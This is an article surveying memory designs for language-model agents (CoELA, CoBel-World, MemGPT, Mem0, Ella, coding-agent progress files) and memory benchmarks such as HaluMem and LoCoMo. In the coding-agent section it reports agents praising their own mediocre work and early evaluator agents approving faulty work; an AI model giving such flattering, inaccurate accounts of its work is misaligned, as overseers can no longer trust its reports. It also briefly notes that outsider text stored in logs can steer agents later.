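The top line is a zero-order belief, which is a belief about the world. Alice writes it when she sees Bob with a banana. The line below it is a first-order belief, which is a belief about what someone else believes. Alice writes it when Bob messages her that he has found an apple in the bedroom. Storing Bob's claim as his belief allows for the possibility that he is wrong. It also helps Alice keep track of which facts only she has seen.

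Before the task starts, the agents draw up a shared set of rules about the task's constraints and their own abilities, with each agent reviewing what the others propose. During the task, the language model goes through the following steps:

1. It revises Alice's beliefs about the world and about Bob, using the latest observations and messages.
2. It predicts how the world may change and makes a plan for Alice.
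3. It predicts Bob's beliefs and infers his likely plan.
4. It looks for important facts that only one of them knows, and for conflicts such as two plans to explore the same room.
5. If it finds a problem, Alice sends a message with the missing facts and her intention. Otherwise she usually just acts.

CoELA, by contrast, drafts a message each time it plans, before deciding whether to send it. CoBel-World alternates between revising and predicting beliefs, an approach that comes from the Bayesian filter, a standard method for estimating something that cannot be observed directly. Its notation cannot express the probabilities that a true Bayesian filter calculates, so the language model has to judge informally how likely each belief is.

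Wang and colleagues ran both systems three times on each of three backbone models. All three models are newer than the GPT-4 used in CoELA's original experiments, but none is among the leading models of late 2026.

| Backbone | System | Targets delivered in TDW-MAT | Message tokens per episode in TDW-MAT | Steps in C-WAH with images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | CoELA | 77% | 3,735 | 120 |
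| | CoBel-World | 85% | 1,475 | 99 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | CoELA | 63% | 3,000 | 135 |
| | CoBel-World | 80% | 641 | 86 |
| GPT-4o | CoELA | 81% | 2,512 | 99 |
| | CoBel-World | 85% | 901 | 71 |

CoBel-World did better than CoELA with every backbone. The gap in TDW-MAT was widest with DeepSeek V3.2, where CoELA scored well below the 76% achieved by a pair of rule-based planners that used no language model. The token counts cover only communication, but CoBel-World also has the model revise and predict beliefs and plan for two agents, so shorter messages do not necessarily reduce its total token use.

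The notation contributed little. With GPT-4o in the version of C-WAH that lists objects as text, the full system needed 52 steps, and a version that wrote its beliefs in ordinary prose needed 55. Removing belief revision and prediction raised the number to 68, worse than CoELA's 61 in the same setting. Reasoning about the partner therefore seems to account for most of the gain. It can help even when only one agent does it. In TDW-MAT, a team of one CoBel-World agent and one CoELA agent delivered 73% of the targets, compared with 63% for two CoELA agents and 80% for two CoBel-World agents.

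The record can contain invented beliefs because a language model writes it. Wang and colleagues report failures in which later plans relied on such a belief. CoELA's record of its partner is cruder, but ordinary code fills it in from what the camera shows.

### Why similarity search can't keep a tally

These records help when an agent needs a tally, which requires every relevant entry from its history and no others. The agent could in principle search a log of everything that happened instead, but similarity search returns only the few entries closest to a query, which suits questions that one or two entries can answer.

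Suppose Alice searched her log at step 1,313 for pens she had delivered. Some entries record her grasping a pen and putting it into a basket, and several messages mention a different pen that nobody has collected. The entry for the delivery reads "transport objects I'm holding to the bed" and doesn't mention a pen, so it could easily rank below all of these. No query can retrieve the fact that the lighter is still missing, because the log only records things that happened. A progress record avoids these problems because the agent updates the count once, when it sees the delivered object.

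*How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* measured how much task state matters, using simulated purchasing projects. A brief lists the steps of a project, such as selecting a vendor, and each step's prerequisites. Over 44 turns, a scripted user asks for steps out of order, cancels one and changes some prerequisites. The user also sets traps, such as mentioning a finished step without asking the agent to repeat it.

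To carry out a step, the agent writes a line containing a code from the brief and the work-order number from the current request. A program checks these lines by exact match. An episode lasts 44 turns and succeeds only if the agent performs every eligible step exactly once when asked, repeats a step only on explicit instruction, and does nothing else.

The main experiments used Qwen3-235B, an open model, which did not reason before each reply. The table shows the share of 128 episodes that succeeded at each project size. The lenient score, in brackets, ignores codes that the agent quoted while declining to act. Every agent also had the brief.

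| What the agent had | 10 steps | 15 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Last two exchanges and the five most similar earlier ones | 0% (0%) | 2% (2%) |
| Last two exchanges and Mem0's extracted facts | 0% (0%) | 0% (0%) |
| Full transcript | 38% (50%) | 50% (66%) |
| Full transcript and Mem0's extracted facts | 43% (48%) | 45% (54%) |
| Full transcript and the five most similar exchanges | 67% (73%) | 71% (77%) |
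| Full transcript and an accurate checklist | 55% (79%) | 59% (77%) |
| Full transcript and a status list the agent wrote itself | 70% (81%) | 79% (80%) |
| Full transcript and an instruction each turn, based on the task state | 84% (90%) | 87% (92%) |
| The same instruction, and a gate that refuses invalid steps | 98% (98%) | 98% (98%) |

Agents almost never succeeded when search replaced the transcript, even though the search software was working. The similarity index returned results on every turn once it had an entry, and Mem0 returned results on about 90% of turns. But the retrieved text didn't cover everything a request depended on, or show which of the work it mentioned was finished. In the ten-step projects, agents with Mem0 left out eligible steps 299 times, compared with 35 times for agents with the full transcript.

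Search was more useful as an addition to the transcript, but only if it returned past exchanges word for word. Those exchanges included the line the agent had used to carry out a step, and agents that saw this line did not repeat the step. Mem0's paraphrases did not prevent such repeats. In the longer projects, agents with Mem0 wrongly repeated a step on 71 turns, and on 57 of those turns the retrieved text had named the step and its original work order.

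The checklist results depend heavily on the scoring. By the strict score, adding an accurate checklist to the full transcript raised the score by only 9 points in the longer projects, and a list that the agent wrote itself did much better. By the lenient score, the two lists were almost equal and both clearly beat the transcript alone. In many of the apparent failures, the agent correctly declined to repeat a step but quoted its code. Whether quoting the code does harm depends on what the receiving software does with it.

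CoELA mostly shows its records to the language model and leaves the model to apply them. The program also restricts the planner to a list of available actions. In the C-WAH prompt, that list still included an apple the team didn't need. The program could filter out objects once the team has enough of them, counting those the partner is holding, just as it could refuse a step that is already finished.

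### Limits of enforcing the record

A gate depends on the accuracy of its record. When *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* introduced random errors into the stored state, success with the gate fell from 98% to 72% at an average of 0.8 errors per episode, and to 6% at about 6.5. False "done" marks were the most damaging errors. All 12 episodes in which a false "done" mark was the only error failed, because the agent relied on the mark and skipped the step. Recomputing the completed steps from the log of accepted work orders would have corrected 409 of the 417 decisions that the errors had changed. A log is therefore worth keeping as a backup for the state record, even though searching it is a poor replacement.

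The gate also relied on a language model to match each request to a step. After another model reworded the requests, success with the gate fell from 100% to 78% on a subset of 64 episodes, while success with the checklist barely changed. On PM-Bench, a benchmark where the agent must recognise from free text that something is due, showing the record worked at least as well as enforcing it. Qwen3-235B scored 77% with the record displayed and 70% to 72% with the gates. Software can check whether an object is on the bed, but recognising a partner's intention is closer to the PM-Bench task. A gate that acted on a wrong guess about Bob could stop Alice from doing useful work. The experiments did not include state shared between several agents.

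Stronger reasoning narrowed the differences. When Qwen3-235B reasoned before each reply, it completed 80% of the ten-step projects with only the transcript. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a stronger model, completed all 32 of its test episodes that way when the brief stated that each step should happen only once, and 16 without that sentence.

### Progress files and to-do lists in coding agents

Coding agents that work for hours face the same problem when a task outlasts a context window, so their developers usually have them write the task state to files. AI Engineer (2026) describes a design that Anthropic published in November 2025. An initial agent turns a request, such as one to clone the messaging program Slack, into a list of features, each flagged as passing or failing its tests. It also creates a progress file, a start-up script and a Git repository for version control. Each later session starts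 by reading the progress file. Anthropic stored the feature list in JSON, a structured data format, because its models were less likely to overwrite it than a list in Markdown.

Unfinished features stay on this list with their flags unset, so the agent can see what remains, whereas CoELA's planner has to work it out by subtracting what has been done. A template from Awesome Copilot, a collection of instructions for GitHub's coding assistant, likewise has a heading for "what's left to build", next to what works and the known issues. Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, saves to-do lists between sessions, with each task's status and the files the agent changed.

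Users on OpenAI's forum reconstructed a plan template for Codex from a conference talk. Their version, in *Plans.md file mentioned in the Shipping with Codex talk at Dev Day*, has sections for progress, discoveries and decisions that the agent must keep current. The template requires that an agent with no memory of earlier work be able to follow the plan from top to bottom and produce a working result.

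A progress file is misleading if the agent marks unfinished work as done. In an engineering article on long-running agents, Anthropic reports that agents confidently praised their own output even when it was plainly mediocre. Anthropic therefore added a separate evaluator agent, which clicked through the running application as a user would. Before each stage of work, the two agents agreed on criteria for calling it done, including 27 for the level editor of a game-making program. The evaluator needed several rounds of adjustment because early versions found real faults and then approved the work anyway. Completion is easier for CoELA to judge, since it only has to see whether an object has reached the bed.

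Some of these mechanisms have become unnecessary as models have improved. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work too early as its context window filled, so Anthropic cleared the window between sessions and started a fresh agent from a hand-off file, which had to contain everything the new agent needed. Claude Opus 4.5 mostly did not do this, so Anthropic stopped the resets. With Opus 4.6, Anthropic also stopped dividing the work into single features.

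To-do lists within a session have followed the same course. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, each item on the list is pending, in progress or completed. The original tool rewrote the whole list at every change, and Anthropic later replaced it with tools that create or update one item at a time. By late 2026, these tools were on by default only for Claude Opus 4.7, Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 and earlier models. According to Anthropic's documentation, newer models keep track of multi-step work without a written list, and the tools are recommended only for applications that log or display the agent's progress. However capable the model is, a new session still starts without the old conversation, so Anthropic's *Memory tool* provides a directory of files that Claude can read and edit across sessions.

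## Logs of past actions and conversations

CoELA's program adds every high-level action and message to the episodic log, keeps only the last K actions and the last D messages, and copies these into each prompt.

Zhang and colleagues say the limits make storage more efficient, but they don't give values for K and D. Text takes up very little storage, so the practical benefit is a shorter prompt. The prompt from step 1,313 contains ten actions and three messages, plus two fixed messages in which Alice and Bob promise to report what they find. The program puts these two messages at the start of every dialogue history to encourage useful communication. Alice's oldest logged action is a trip to the bedroom at step 396, so the log no longer includes anything she did before that.

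### What a sliding window forgets

Losing old actions from the log does little harm, because their results are usually stored elsewhere in memory. The map shows which rooms Alice has explored, and the progress record shows what has reached the bed. But the content of a message may be stored only in the log.

Suppose D is 3. Bob walks through the kitchen with both hands full, sees the lighter and tells Alice where it is. Alice has never been in the kitchen, so the lighter isn't on her map. She then writes that she is going to the office, Bob reports delivering a key, and Alice suggests meeting at the bed. When she sends that suggestion, the program drops Bob's message about the lighter. Her next prompt still lists a lighter among the goals but describes the kitchen only as unexplored, so she may well search two living rooms first. Bob's map still shows the lighter. Alice could ask him, but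 that would take time, and her prompt contains no sign that he knows where it is.

A larger D would only postpone the loss. A better remedy is to copy the location to the map when the message arrives. Conventional planning programs that exchange fixed sentences already do this. When one program enters a room, it lists the target objects and empty containers there, and the other updates its estimate of where things are. CoELA would need a language model to extract the location from Bob's free text, and it should store the location as Bob's claim, as CoBel-World does.

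### Four ways to keep more

| System | What it writes | When it writes | What it discards |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoELA | Actions and messages | At each action or message | All but the last K actions and D messages |
| Generative Agents | Everything the agent perceives, with the time | At each observation | Nothing |
| MemGPT | Every message, plus notes the model chooses to make | At each message; notes when the model decides | Nothing from storage, but old messages leave the prompt |
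| Mem0 | Short facts | After each pair of messages | Details the model doesn't extract; facts that later messages contradict |
| Ella | Events with time, place and image; facts filed under names | At new observations and at the end of each conversation | The exact wording of conversations |

Each character in the simulated town of *Generative Agents* (2023) has a memory stream, a comprehensive record of observations such as what the character did or saw someone else do. The whole stream would distract the model and is too long for its context window, so the program retrieves a few entries based on their combined score for recency, importance and relevance. Bob's message would stay in such a stream permanently, but Alice's planner would receive it only if it scored highly enough.

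Packer, Wooders and colleagues (2023), in *MemGPT*, borrow a technique from operating systems, which make a computer's memory seem larger by moving data between fast memory and disk. MemGPT's prompt consists of fixed instructions, a block of notes that the model can edit, and a queue of recent messages. The program also saves every message to a searchable database. With the 8,192-token window of the original GPT-4 and the example settings that Packer and colleagues give, it works as follows:

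1. When the prompt reaches about 5,700 tokens (70% of the window), the program warns the model that it will soon remove messages. The model can copy important details into its notes or into a separate long-term store.
2. When the prompt reaches 8,192 tokens, the program removes about 4,100 tokens of messages from the front of the queue.
3. The model combines the removed messages with the previous summary into a new summary, which takes their place.
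4. If the model needs a removed message later, it can call a search function, and the program adds the results to the end of the queue.

The model can therefore recover a removed message, but only if it detects the need to search for it. Du calls the failure to detect this need "memory blindness". Removing the wrong record produces no error message either, only a slightly worse answer, so developers need detailed logs of memory operations to find such mistakes.

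In a 2023 test, GPT-4 with MemGPT correctly answered 92.5% of questions about earlier conversations, compared with 32.1% for GPT-4 with only a summary of them. Each history had five sessions of about a dozen messages. At roughly 50 tokens per message, the average Packer and colleagues use elsewhere, a whole history would be about 3,000 tokens and would have fitted in GPT-4's window. Searching the original messages worked much better than relying on a summary, but the test doesn't show whether MemGPT works better than including the whole history in the prompt.

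Mem0 (Chhikara, Khant and colleagues, 2025) stores facts instead of messages. After each pair of messages, typically one from the user and the assistant's reply, a language model extracts the facts worth keeping. It reads the pair along with ten earlier messages and a summary of the conversation. For each new fact, the program looks up the ten most similar stored facts. The model then chooses whether to add the new fact, expand an old one, delete an old one that the new information contradicts, or change nothing.

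If a user mentions being vegetarian, for example, the model adds that fact. If the user later says they also avoid dairy, the model can expand the entry, and if they start eating meat again, the model can delete it. The store stays small, but later searches can't find anything the model failed to extract, and a mistaken deletion removes a correct fact. A second version of Mem0 stores relations between people, places and things as a graph. It marks contradicted relations as invalid instead of deleting them, so the agent can still answer questions about the past.

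Ella (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a later agent from some of CoELA's developers, has two long-term stores. The episodic store holds events, each with a time, coordinates, the name of the place, a description and an image from the agent's camera. The semantic store holds facts filed under the names of people, places and objects, and includes the map. When a conversation ends, a language model summarises it as a new event and extracts any new facts for the semantic store. Bob's remark about the lighter could therefore be kept as a fact about the lighter, if the model extracted it.

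The tests for Ella take place in simulated districts of New York, London and Detroit, each with 15 agents. The agents first spend nine simulated hours getting to know the area and one another. In one test, two groups have six hours to persuade others to come to their party. In the other, only the leader of each group knows what it has to buy, and the group has three hours to buy it.

| Agent | Agents at a party | Items bought | Conversations during the shopping test |
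|---|---|---|---|
| Ella | 53% | 33% | 15 |
| Generative Agents | 33% | 8% | 79 |
| CoELA | 25% | 4% | 551 |

In the Ella paper, Zhang and colleagues blame CoELA's results on its lack of long-term memory. After several hours, the CoELA agents organising the party could no longer recall its details, and the leaders had lost track of what to buy. This explanation is plausible because CoELA has a short message window and sends many messages, each of which pushes out an old one. The comparison has weaknesses, though. The original CoELA had the goal in every prompt, while the version in this test received a character profile instead of a task description. Generative Agents ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo, while Ella and CoELA ran on GPT-4o. In New York, Ella and CoELA each brought 7 of 15 agents to a party. The main experiments also include no version of Ella without its memory.

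Because a log carries other people's text into later prompts, a message from an outsider can influence an agent's actions long after it arrives.

### How accurately memory systems record conversations

An agent may give a wrong answer about an earlier conversation because of what it stored, an update it missed or how it used the stored entries. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2026) test storage, updating and use separately in *HaluMem*. They invented 20 users, gave each a profile, preferences and 10 to 20 years of life events, and had language models write the users' conversations with an assistant. The data include about 15,000 annotated facts and 3,467 questions. Human annotators checked 700 sessions and judged 95.7% of the items correct.

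The medium version of the test averages 160,000 tokens per user. The long version contains the same facts and questions, but adds unrelated exchanges, such as maths problems, to bring the total to about a million tokens. After each session, the test compares the system's entries with the annotated facts. It also checks updates, such as a new job title after a promotion. GPT-4o answers each question using 20 retrieved entries.

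The table gives the results for the medium version, followed by those for the long version.

| System | Annotated facts stored | Stored entries that are correct | Updates made correctly | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MemOS | 74% → 82% | 60% → 44% | 62% → 65% | 67% → 64% |
| Zep | – | – | 47% → 37% | 55% → 50% |
| Mem0 with graph | 43% → 2% | 62% → 41% | 25% → 1% | 55% → 32% |
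| Supermemory | 42% → 53% | 61% → 30% | 16% → 17% | 54% → 54% |
| Mem0 | 43% → 3% | 61% → 46% | 26% → 1% | 53% → 28% |
| Memobase | 15% → 6% | 32% → 26% | 5% → 4% | 35% → 34% |

(Zep's interface doesn't return all the entries from a session, so Chen and colleagues could not score its extraction.)

Even in the medium version, most systems stored fewer than half of the annotated facts. Nearly all update errors were omissions. Mem0 missed 74% of the updates in the medium version and made a wrong update in fewer than 1% of cases. Chen and colleagues trace most of these omissions to extraction, since a system can't update a fact it never stored.

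Scoring only the final answers would have hidden much of this. In the long version, Mem0 stored 3% of the facts but still answered 28% of the questions correctly, likely because 828 of the questions (24%) are about details that nobody mentioned. The correct response to those questions is that the information is missing, which is easy to give when the store is nearly empty.

MemOS stored the most facts, but it did so by recording almost everything, with about 72,000 entries in the medium version. Chen and colleagues planted 2,648 false details that the assistant mentions and the user never confirms. MemOS stored 55% of them in the medium version and 71% in the long one. Memobase stored only 19% in the medium version, but it also missed most of the true facts. Several of HaluMem's authors also helped develop MemOS, so an independent test of its lead would be useful.

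Entries can also go wrong when the language model breaks the format that the memory software expects. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Agentic Memory*, counted these format errors in two systems. In SimpleMem, which writes short, simple entries, they occurred in 1.2% of memory operations with GPT-4o mini and 4.8% with Qwen-2.5-3B, a small open model. In Nemori, which divides conversations into episodes, the rates were 18% and 30%. The software could recover from the errors counted, so these are not rates of lost entries, but they suggest that elaborate memory structures are riskier with a weak language model.

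### What LoCoMo and LongMemEval test

Most developers measure only the final answers, usually on one of two benchmarks. For LoCoMo, as *Hippocampus* (2026) describes, two language-model agents with invented personalities and timelines of events talked to each other over many sessions, and people then corrected inconsistencies. The version in common use has ten conversations. *AMA* (2026) gives averages of 27 sessions per conversation and 22 turns per session. It divides 1,540 questions into four types:

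- 841 single-hop questions, which need one detail from the conversation
- 282 multi-hop questions, which need several details combined
- 321 temporal questions, about dates and the order of events
- 96 open-domain questions, which also need general knowledge

The full set has 1,986 questions, according to *LycheeMemory V2* (2026). Of these, 446 are adversarial: they ask about something the conversation doesn't contain, and the right response is to say so. Many studies leave them out. *Memory is Reconstructed, Not Retrieved* (2026) does so because most of the systems it compares don't support such questions.

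LongMemEval has 500 questions, each with its own history of conversations between a user and an assistant. It tests whether a system can find a detail, combine information from several sessions, reason about time, keep track of facts that change, and decline to answer when the information is missing. Histories average about 115,000 tokens in LongMemEval-S and more than a million in LongMemEval-M. LongMemEval is a better test than LoCoMo for an agent whose surroundings change, because LoCoMo has no questions designed around updated facts.

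### Comparisons with the full transcript

A LoCoMo conversation is short enough for a current model to read in full before each answer. In 2025, Chhikara and colleagues compared this approach with their own system, Mem0, and other systems. GPT-4o mini wrote the answers, and a second language model graded them.

| What the model received | Correct answers | Tokens supplied | Median response time |
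|---|---|---|---|
| Full transcript | 72.9% | 26,031 | 9.9 s |
| Mem0 with graph | 68.4% | 3,616 | 1.1 s |
| Mem0 | 66.9% | 1,764 | 0.7 s |
| Zep | 66.0% | 3,911 | 1.3 s |
| Two most similar passages of 256 tokens | 61.0% | about 512 | 0.8 s |
| A-Mem | 48.4% | 2,520 | 1.4 s |

The full transcript gave the most accurate answers. Mem0 was six percentage points less accurate, but it responded much faster and used 93% fewer tokens. However, Chhikara and colleagues left out the adversarial questions, and the full transcript may do worst on those.

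*Evaluating Long-Term Memory for Long-Context Question Answering* (Terranova, Ross and Birch, 2025) kept LoCoMo's adversarial questions in its evaluation. GPT-4o mini identified only 53% of them as unanswerable when given the full transcript, but 84% when given the ten utterances most similar to the question, about 650 tokens. The adversarial questions closely resemble things the speakers did say, so a longer transcript contains more material that could lead to a wrong answer. A model can also score well on these questions by refusing too often. The small model Qwen2.5-7B got 96% on adversarial questions when it had both retrieved utterances and examples of past answers, but only 6% on multi-hop questions.

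When Terranova and colleagues tested GPT-4o mini on transcripts of real meetings, it did best with the full text. The transcripts averaged about 13,000 tokens, and none of the questions were adversarial. The models tested were small ones from 2024, and stronger models may be harder to mislead.

Jiang and colleagues argue that many benchmarks have become too short to show whether an agent needs a memory module. They propose reporting the difference between the two scores:

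Δ = score with the memory system − score with the full transcript

For Mem0 in the table above, Δ = 66.9 − 72.9 = −6.0 points. Mem0 saved time and tokens but did not make the answers more accurate. Of the benchmarks that Jiang and colleagues review, only LongMemEval-M clearly exceeds what most models can read at once. They consider LongMemEval-S borderline because it just fits into a window of 128,000 tokens, and many current models accept far more. They base these judgements on the size and structure of each benchmark, not on measurements of Δ. They also point out that a memory system can be useful because it is fast or because its contents are easy to update.

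### Why scores from different papers rarely compare

The grading method can change a score as much as the memory system does. Older studies grade an answer by counting the words it shares with the reference answer. Chhikara and colleagues note that "Alice is born in July" scores well this way even when the reference answer is "Alice was born in March". Jiang and colleagues compared word overlap (the F1 score) with grades that GPT-4o mini gave using instructions from three earlier papers.

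| System | Word overlap | MAGMA's instructions | Nemori's instructions | SimpleMem's instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemori | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.65 |
| MAGMA | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| MemoryOS | 0.41 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| SimpleMem | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| A-Mem | 0.12 | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| MemSkill | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.13 |

Scoring by word overlap hurts A-Mem most, because it tends to phrase correct answers differently from the reference. Jiang and colleagues conclude that a language model is the more reliable judge, since its ranking barely changes with the instructions. First place does change, however, as MAGMA and Nemori each win when the judge uses their own instructions. With the third set of instructions, MAGMA leads by less than two points. Jiang is also the lead developer of MAGMA.

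Nemori's 0.78 is the highest LoCoMo score in this 2026 comparison. The same system gets 0.60 with MAGMA's instructions and 0.45 with Qwen-2.5-3B as the backbone. Other studies from 2026 change the models as well. *From Relevant Memories to Sufficient Evidence* (October 2026) uses Claude Opus 4.5 to build the memories and grade the answers, and tests both Opus 4.5 and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 at answering. Its scores are therefore a poor basis for comparing its system with one that ran on GPT-4o mini. Within the study, though, the comparison between its own system and Nemori is unusually clean. Both read from an identical store, so any difference between them comes from how they use the entries.

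*AMA* and the paper by Chhikara and colleagues also evidently use the same names for different types of question. Mem0's overall score should equal the average of its scores on the four types, weighted by the number of questions in each. With *AMA*'s counts, that average is 62.1%, but Chhikara and colleagues report 66.9%. The average matches their figure exactly if the 841 questions belong to the type they call open-domain, the 282 to single-hop and the 96 to multi-hop. A claim that one system is better at multi-hop questions, for example, may therefore rest on scores for different types of question.

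LoCoMo has only ten conversations, so developers can also easily fit a system to it accidentally. *RL-Guided Temporal Localization for Dual-Channel Retrieval in Long-Horizon Agent Memory* (2026) guards against this by keeping all LoCoMo conversations and questions out of training.

### The cost of writing and reading

Jiang and colleagues also measured how long each system takes to answer a question, and what it costs to build the store beforehand.

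| Method | Seconds per answer | Hours to build | Tokens to build |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full transcript | 1.7 | – | – |
| MemSkill | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.8 million |
| SimpleMem | 1.1 | 3.5 | 1.3 million |
| Nemori | 1.1 | 3.3 | 7.0 million |
| A-Mem | 1.2 | 15.0 | 1.5 million |
| MAGMA | 1.5 | 7.3 | 2.7 million |
| MemoryOS | 32.4 | 7.8 | 4.0 million |

Most of the memory systems answered faster than a model reading the full transcript, but usually by well under a second. MemSkill was by far the fastest and also the least accurate. The time difference was much larger in Chhikara and colleagues' test, where answering took 9.9 seconds with the full transcript and 0.7 seconds with Mem0, so the time a memory system saves probably depends a good deal on how fast the model service processes long prompts.

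Building the store can use more tokens than it saves. Jiang and colleagues report that a LoCoMo conversation is about 20,000 tokens long. Nemori used 7 million tokens, enough to read the full conversation about 350 times, and SimpleMem used 1.3 million, enough for 65 readings. A memory system saves tokens only if the agent consults the store often enough, or if the history grows so long that rereading it takes too many tokens or becomes impossible.

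HaluMem's timings also show that writing memories takes longer than retrieving them. Mem0 took 42 minutes for all the retrieval but 46 hours to process the medium conversations, or 5.5 seconds per exchange. Supermemory took half a second to write each exchange. Developers often run this processing in the background so that users don't have to wait. But if messages arrive faster than the system can process them, the agent has to act before the latest ones are in its store. CoELA avoids this delay by copying each message into its log unchanged.

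## Pre-existing knowledge in weights, code and written procedures

When an episode begins, CoELA's map is blank and its action log is empty, but the agent already has knowledge from three sources. The weights of its language model encode the expectation that food will be in the kitchen, its code lets it walk around a sofa, and a sentence in its prompt states that a basket holds three objects.

### How weights, code and text differ

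| | Model weights | Code | Supplied text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example in CoELA | Food is usually in kitchens | The path-finder and the rules for grasping objects | A container holds three objects |
| How the agent uses it | It influences every answer the model gives | The program runs it | The model reads it in the prompt |
| How a developer inspects it | By asking the model questions, since the numbers are hard to interpret | By reading and testing it | By reading it |
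| How a developer corrects it | By further training, which may change other behaviour too | By editing it | By editing it, though the model may ignore or misread the new version |

Code is the most dependable place for a fixed rule because the program applies it the same way every time. CoELA's prompt describes several rules of the transport task in words, including that a container disappears once the agent delivers it, but Zhang and colleagues report that GPT-4 occasionally misunderstood such rules.

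The weights are useful in situations that nobody wrote a rule for. At step 1,313, Alice still needs a lighter and has explored neither the office nor the kitchen. A language model can guess that small belongings are more likely to be in the office. The rule-based planners in the same experiments instead explore by picking random points in unexplored areas. The guess is good in TDW-MAT because its designers put objects where common sense suggests. In a home where people keep lighters beside the stove, the same guess would send the robot to the wrong room.

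### What CoELA's code does

CoELA's code determines which high-level actions the planner can choose from. TDW-MAT has six kinds: going to a room, exploring the current room, fetching an object or container, filling a container, delivering to the bed and sending a message. The planner can't choose to hand Bob a pen, for example, because the code has no procedure for that.

To fetch a pen, the code computes a route across the map with a path-finder based on A*, a standard search algorithm. A* gives each position it might pass through a score:

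f = g + h

Here g is the length of the route from the start to that position, and h is an estimate of the remaining distance. A* always continues from the position with the lowest f. Suppose one doorway is 3 m into a route and 4 m from the pen in a straight line, while another is 2 m into a route and 6 m from the pen. Their scores are 7 and 8, so A* tries the first doorway first. A* finds the shortest route as long as h never exceeds the true remaining distance. A straight-line distance never does, because walls can only make the walk longer.

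A 3 m walk with one right-angled turn takes 12 movements, at half a metre per step and 15 degrees per turn, followed by a grasp. The language model does not have to choose each of these actions separately. In Alice's log, she set out to fetch a plastic basket at step 585 and chose her next high-level action at step 880, so one decision covered 295 frames.

Zhang and colleagues also tried removing the execution module and having the language model choose every movement. The agents became much slower and, in every trial, struggled to finish any task, though Zhang and colleagues give no completion count. A current model that can process images might do better, but it would still need many more calls than it would with the execution module.

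Keeping movement in code also makes CoELA easier to transfer to a new environment. C-WAH has different movements from TDW-MAT, including opening and closing cabinets, so a developer has to rewrite the procedures but can keep the planning method.

### Fine-tuning CoELA's language model

CoELA's procedures change only when a developer edits the code or fine-tunes the models by training them further on selected examples. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-2-13b-chat, an open model much smaller than the leading models of 2023, to see whether it could replace GPT-4.

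They ran GPT-4 agents through ten training episodes, collected about 2,000 samples of their behaviour and selected 572 by hand for good reasoning and useful communication. They then trained LLaMA-2 on these with LoRA, a method that leaves each original weight matrix W unchanged and adds the product of two much smaller matrices:

W′ = W + BA

If W is 5,120 × 5,120, for example, it contains about 26 million numbers. With a 5,120 × 8 matrix B and an 8 × 5,120 matrix A, training sets only 81,920 numbers, or 0.3% as many.

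The table shows the share of targets that each pair of agents delivered. CoLLaMA is the fine-tuned model.

| Targets | Rule-based planners | LLaMA-2 | CoLLaMA | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.73 | 0.82 |
| Small belongings | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| All | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| All, with perfect object masks | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.85 |

Fine-tuning nearly closed the gap with GPT-4. The test houses had different floor plans from the training houses, so CoLLaMA can't simply have memorised where the rooms were. With only one run per model, however, CoLLaMA's lead over GPT-4 on small belongings may be due to chance. (With perfect masks, GPT-4 was slightly ahead on these too.)

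Before fine-tuning, LLaMA-2 did worse than planners without any language model, so general knowledge about homes was not enough. The fine-tuning examples taught it both how to reason about the task and what to write to a partner, and the experiment doesn't separate the effects of the two. When knowledge is stored in weights, a developer can typically measure an agent's improvement but can't easily find out what it learned.

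### Voyager's skill library

Zhang and colleagues suggest that CoELA's procedural memory could learn in the way that Voyager's does. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Voyager*, describe an agent that plays Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and craft them into tools. GPT-4 proposes tasks for the agent, such as making a stone shovel, and Voyager saves a program for each task it completes. It builds up this library as follows:

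1. **Writing.** GPT-4 writes a JavaScript function for the task. Its prompt includes the game's basic commands, relevant functions from the library and a request to make the new function reusable.
2. **Running.** The program runs the function and returns any errors. In one case, the game reported that the agent was two planks short of making sticks. In another, GPT-4 tried to make an acacia axe, learned that no such item existed and changed the code to make a wooden axe.
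3. **Checking.** A separate GPT-4 call receives the agent's state and the task, and judges whether the agent succeeded. If not, it suggests what to change. After four failed rounds, the agent moves on to another task.
4. **Storing.** If the check succeeds, GPT-3.5 describes the function in words. The program converts the description to a vector and stores it with the code.
5. **Finding.** For a new task, GPT-3.5 drafts a general approach. The program combines this with feedback from the game and retrieves the five functions whose descriptions are most similar.

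A stored function can call older ones, so the agent doesn't have to work out how to make sticks each time it needs a tool. Wang and colleagues tested the finished library in a new Minecraft world with four unfamiliar tasks and three attempts at each. Voyager succeeded in all 12 attempts with the library and in 11 without it. The library also reduced the rounds of prompting needed, from 36 to 19 for making a diamond pickaxe and from 27 to 21 for filling a bucket with lava. AutoGPT, another agent, succeeded in 4 of 12 attempts with Voyager's library and in none without it.

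The benefit was smaller while Voyager was still building the library. Voyager took 11 rounds to make stone tools, compared with 9 for a version without the library, and 21 rounds to make iron tools, compared with 29. Only the full agent made a diamond tool, in one of three runs. These samples are small, but a library should help most with tools that need many earlier steps.

When Wang and colleagues removed the check, Voyager discovered 73% fewer kinds of item. The check sometimes failed to recognise spider string in the agent's inventory as evidence that the agent had beaten a spider. If it instead passed a failed attempt, a faulty function would enter the library, where later functions might call it.

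### Storing prerequisites as a graph

Voyager stores the prerequisites for making a shovel in a function, as lines of code that check for cobblestone, sticks and planks. *Procedural Memory for Language Agents*, published in October 2026, argues for storing such prerequisites in a form that both people and language models can read. It proposes a Goal-Oriented Graph, in which each node is a goal and each link leads to something the agent must have or do first. A diamond axe requires diamonds and sticks, mining diamonds requires an iron pickaxe, and so on down to actions that need no preparation.

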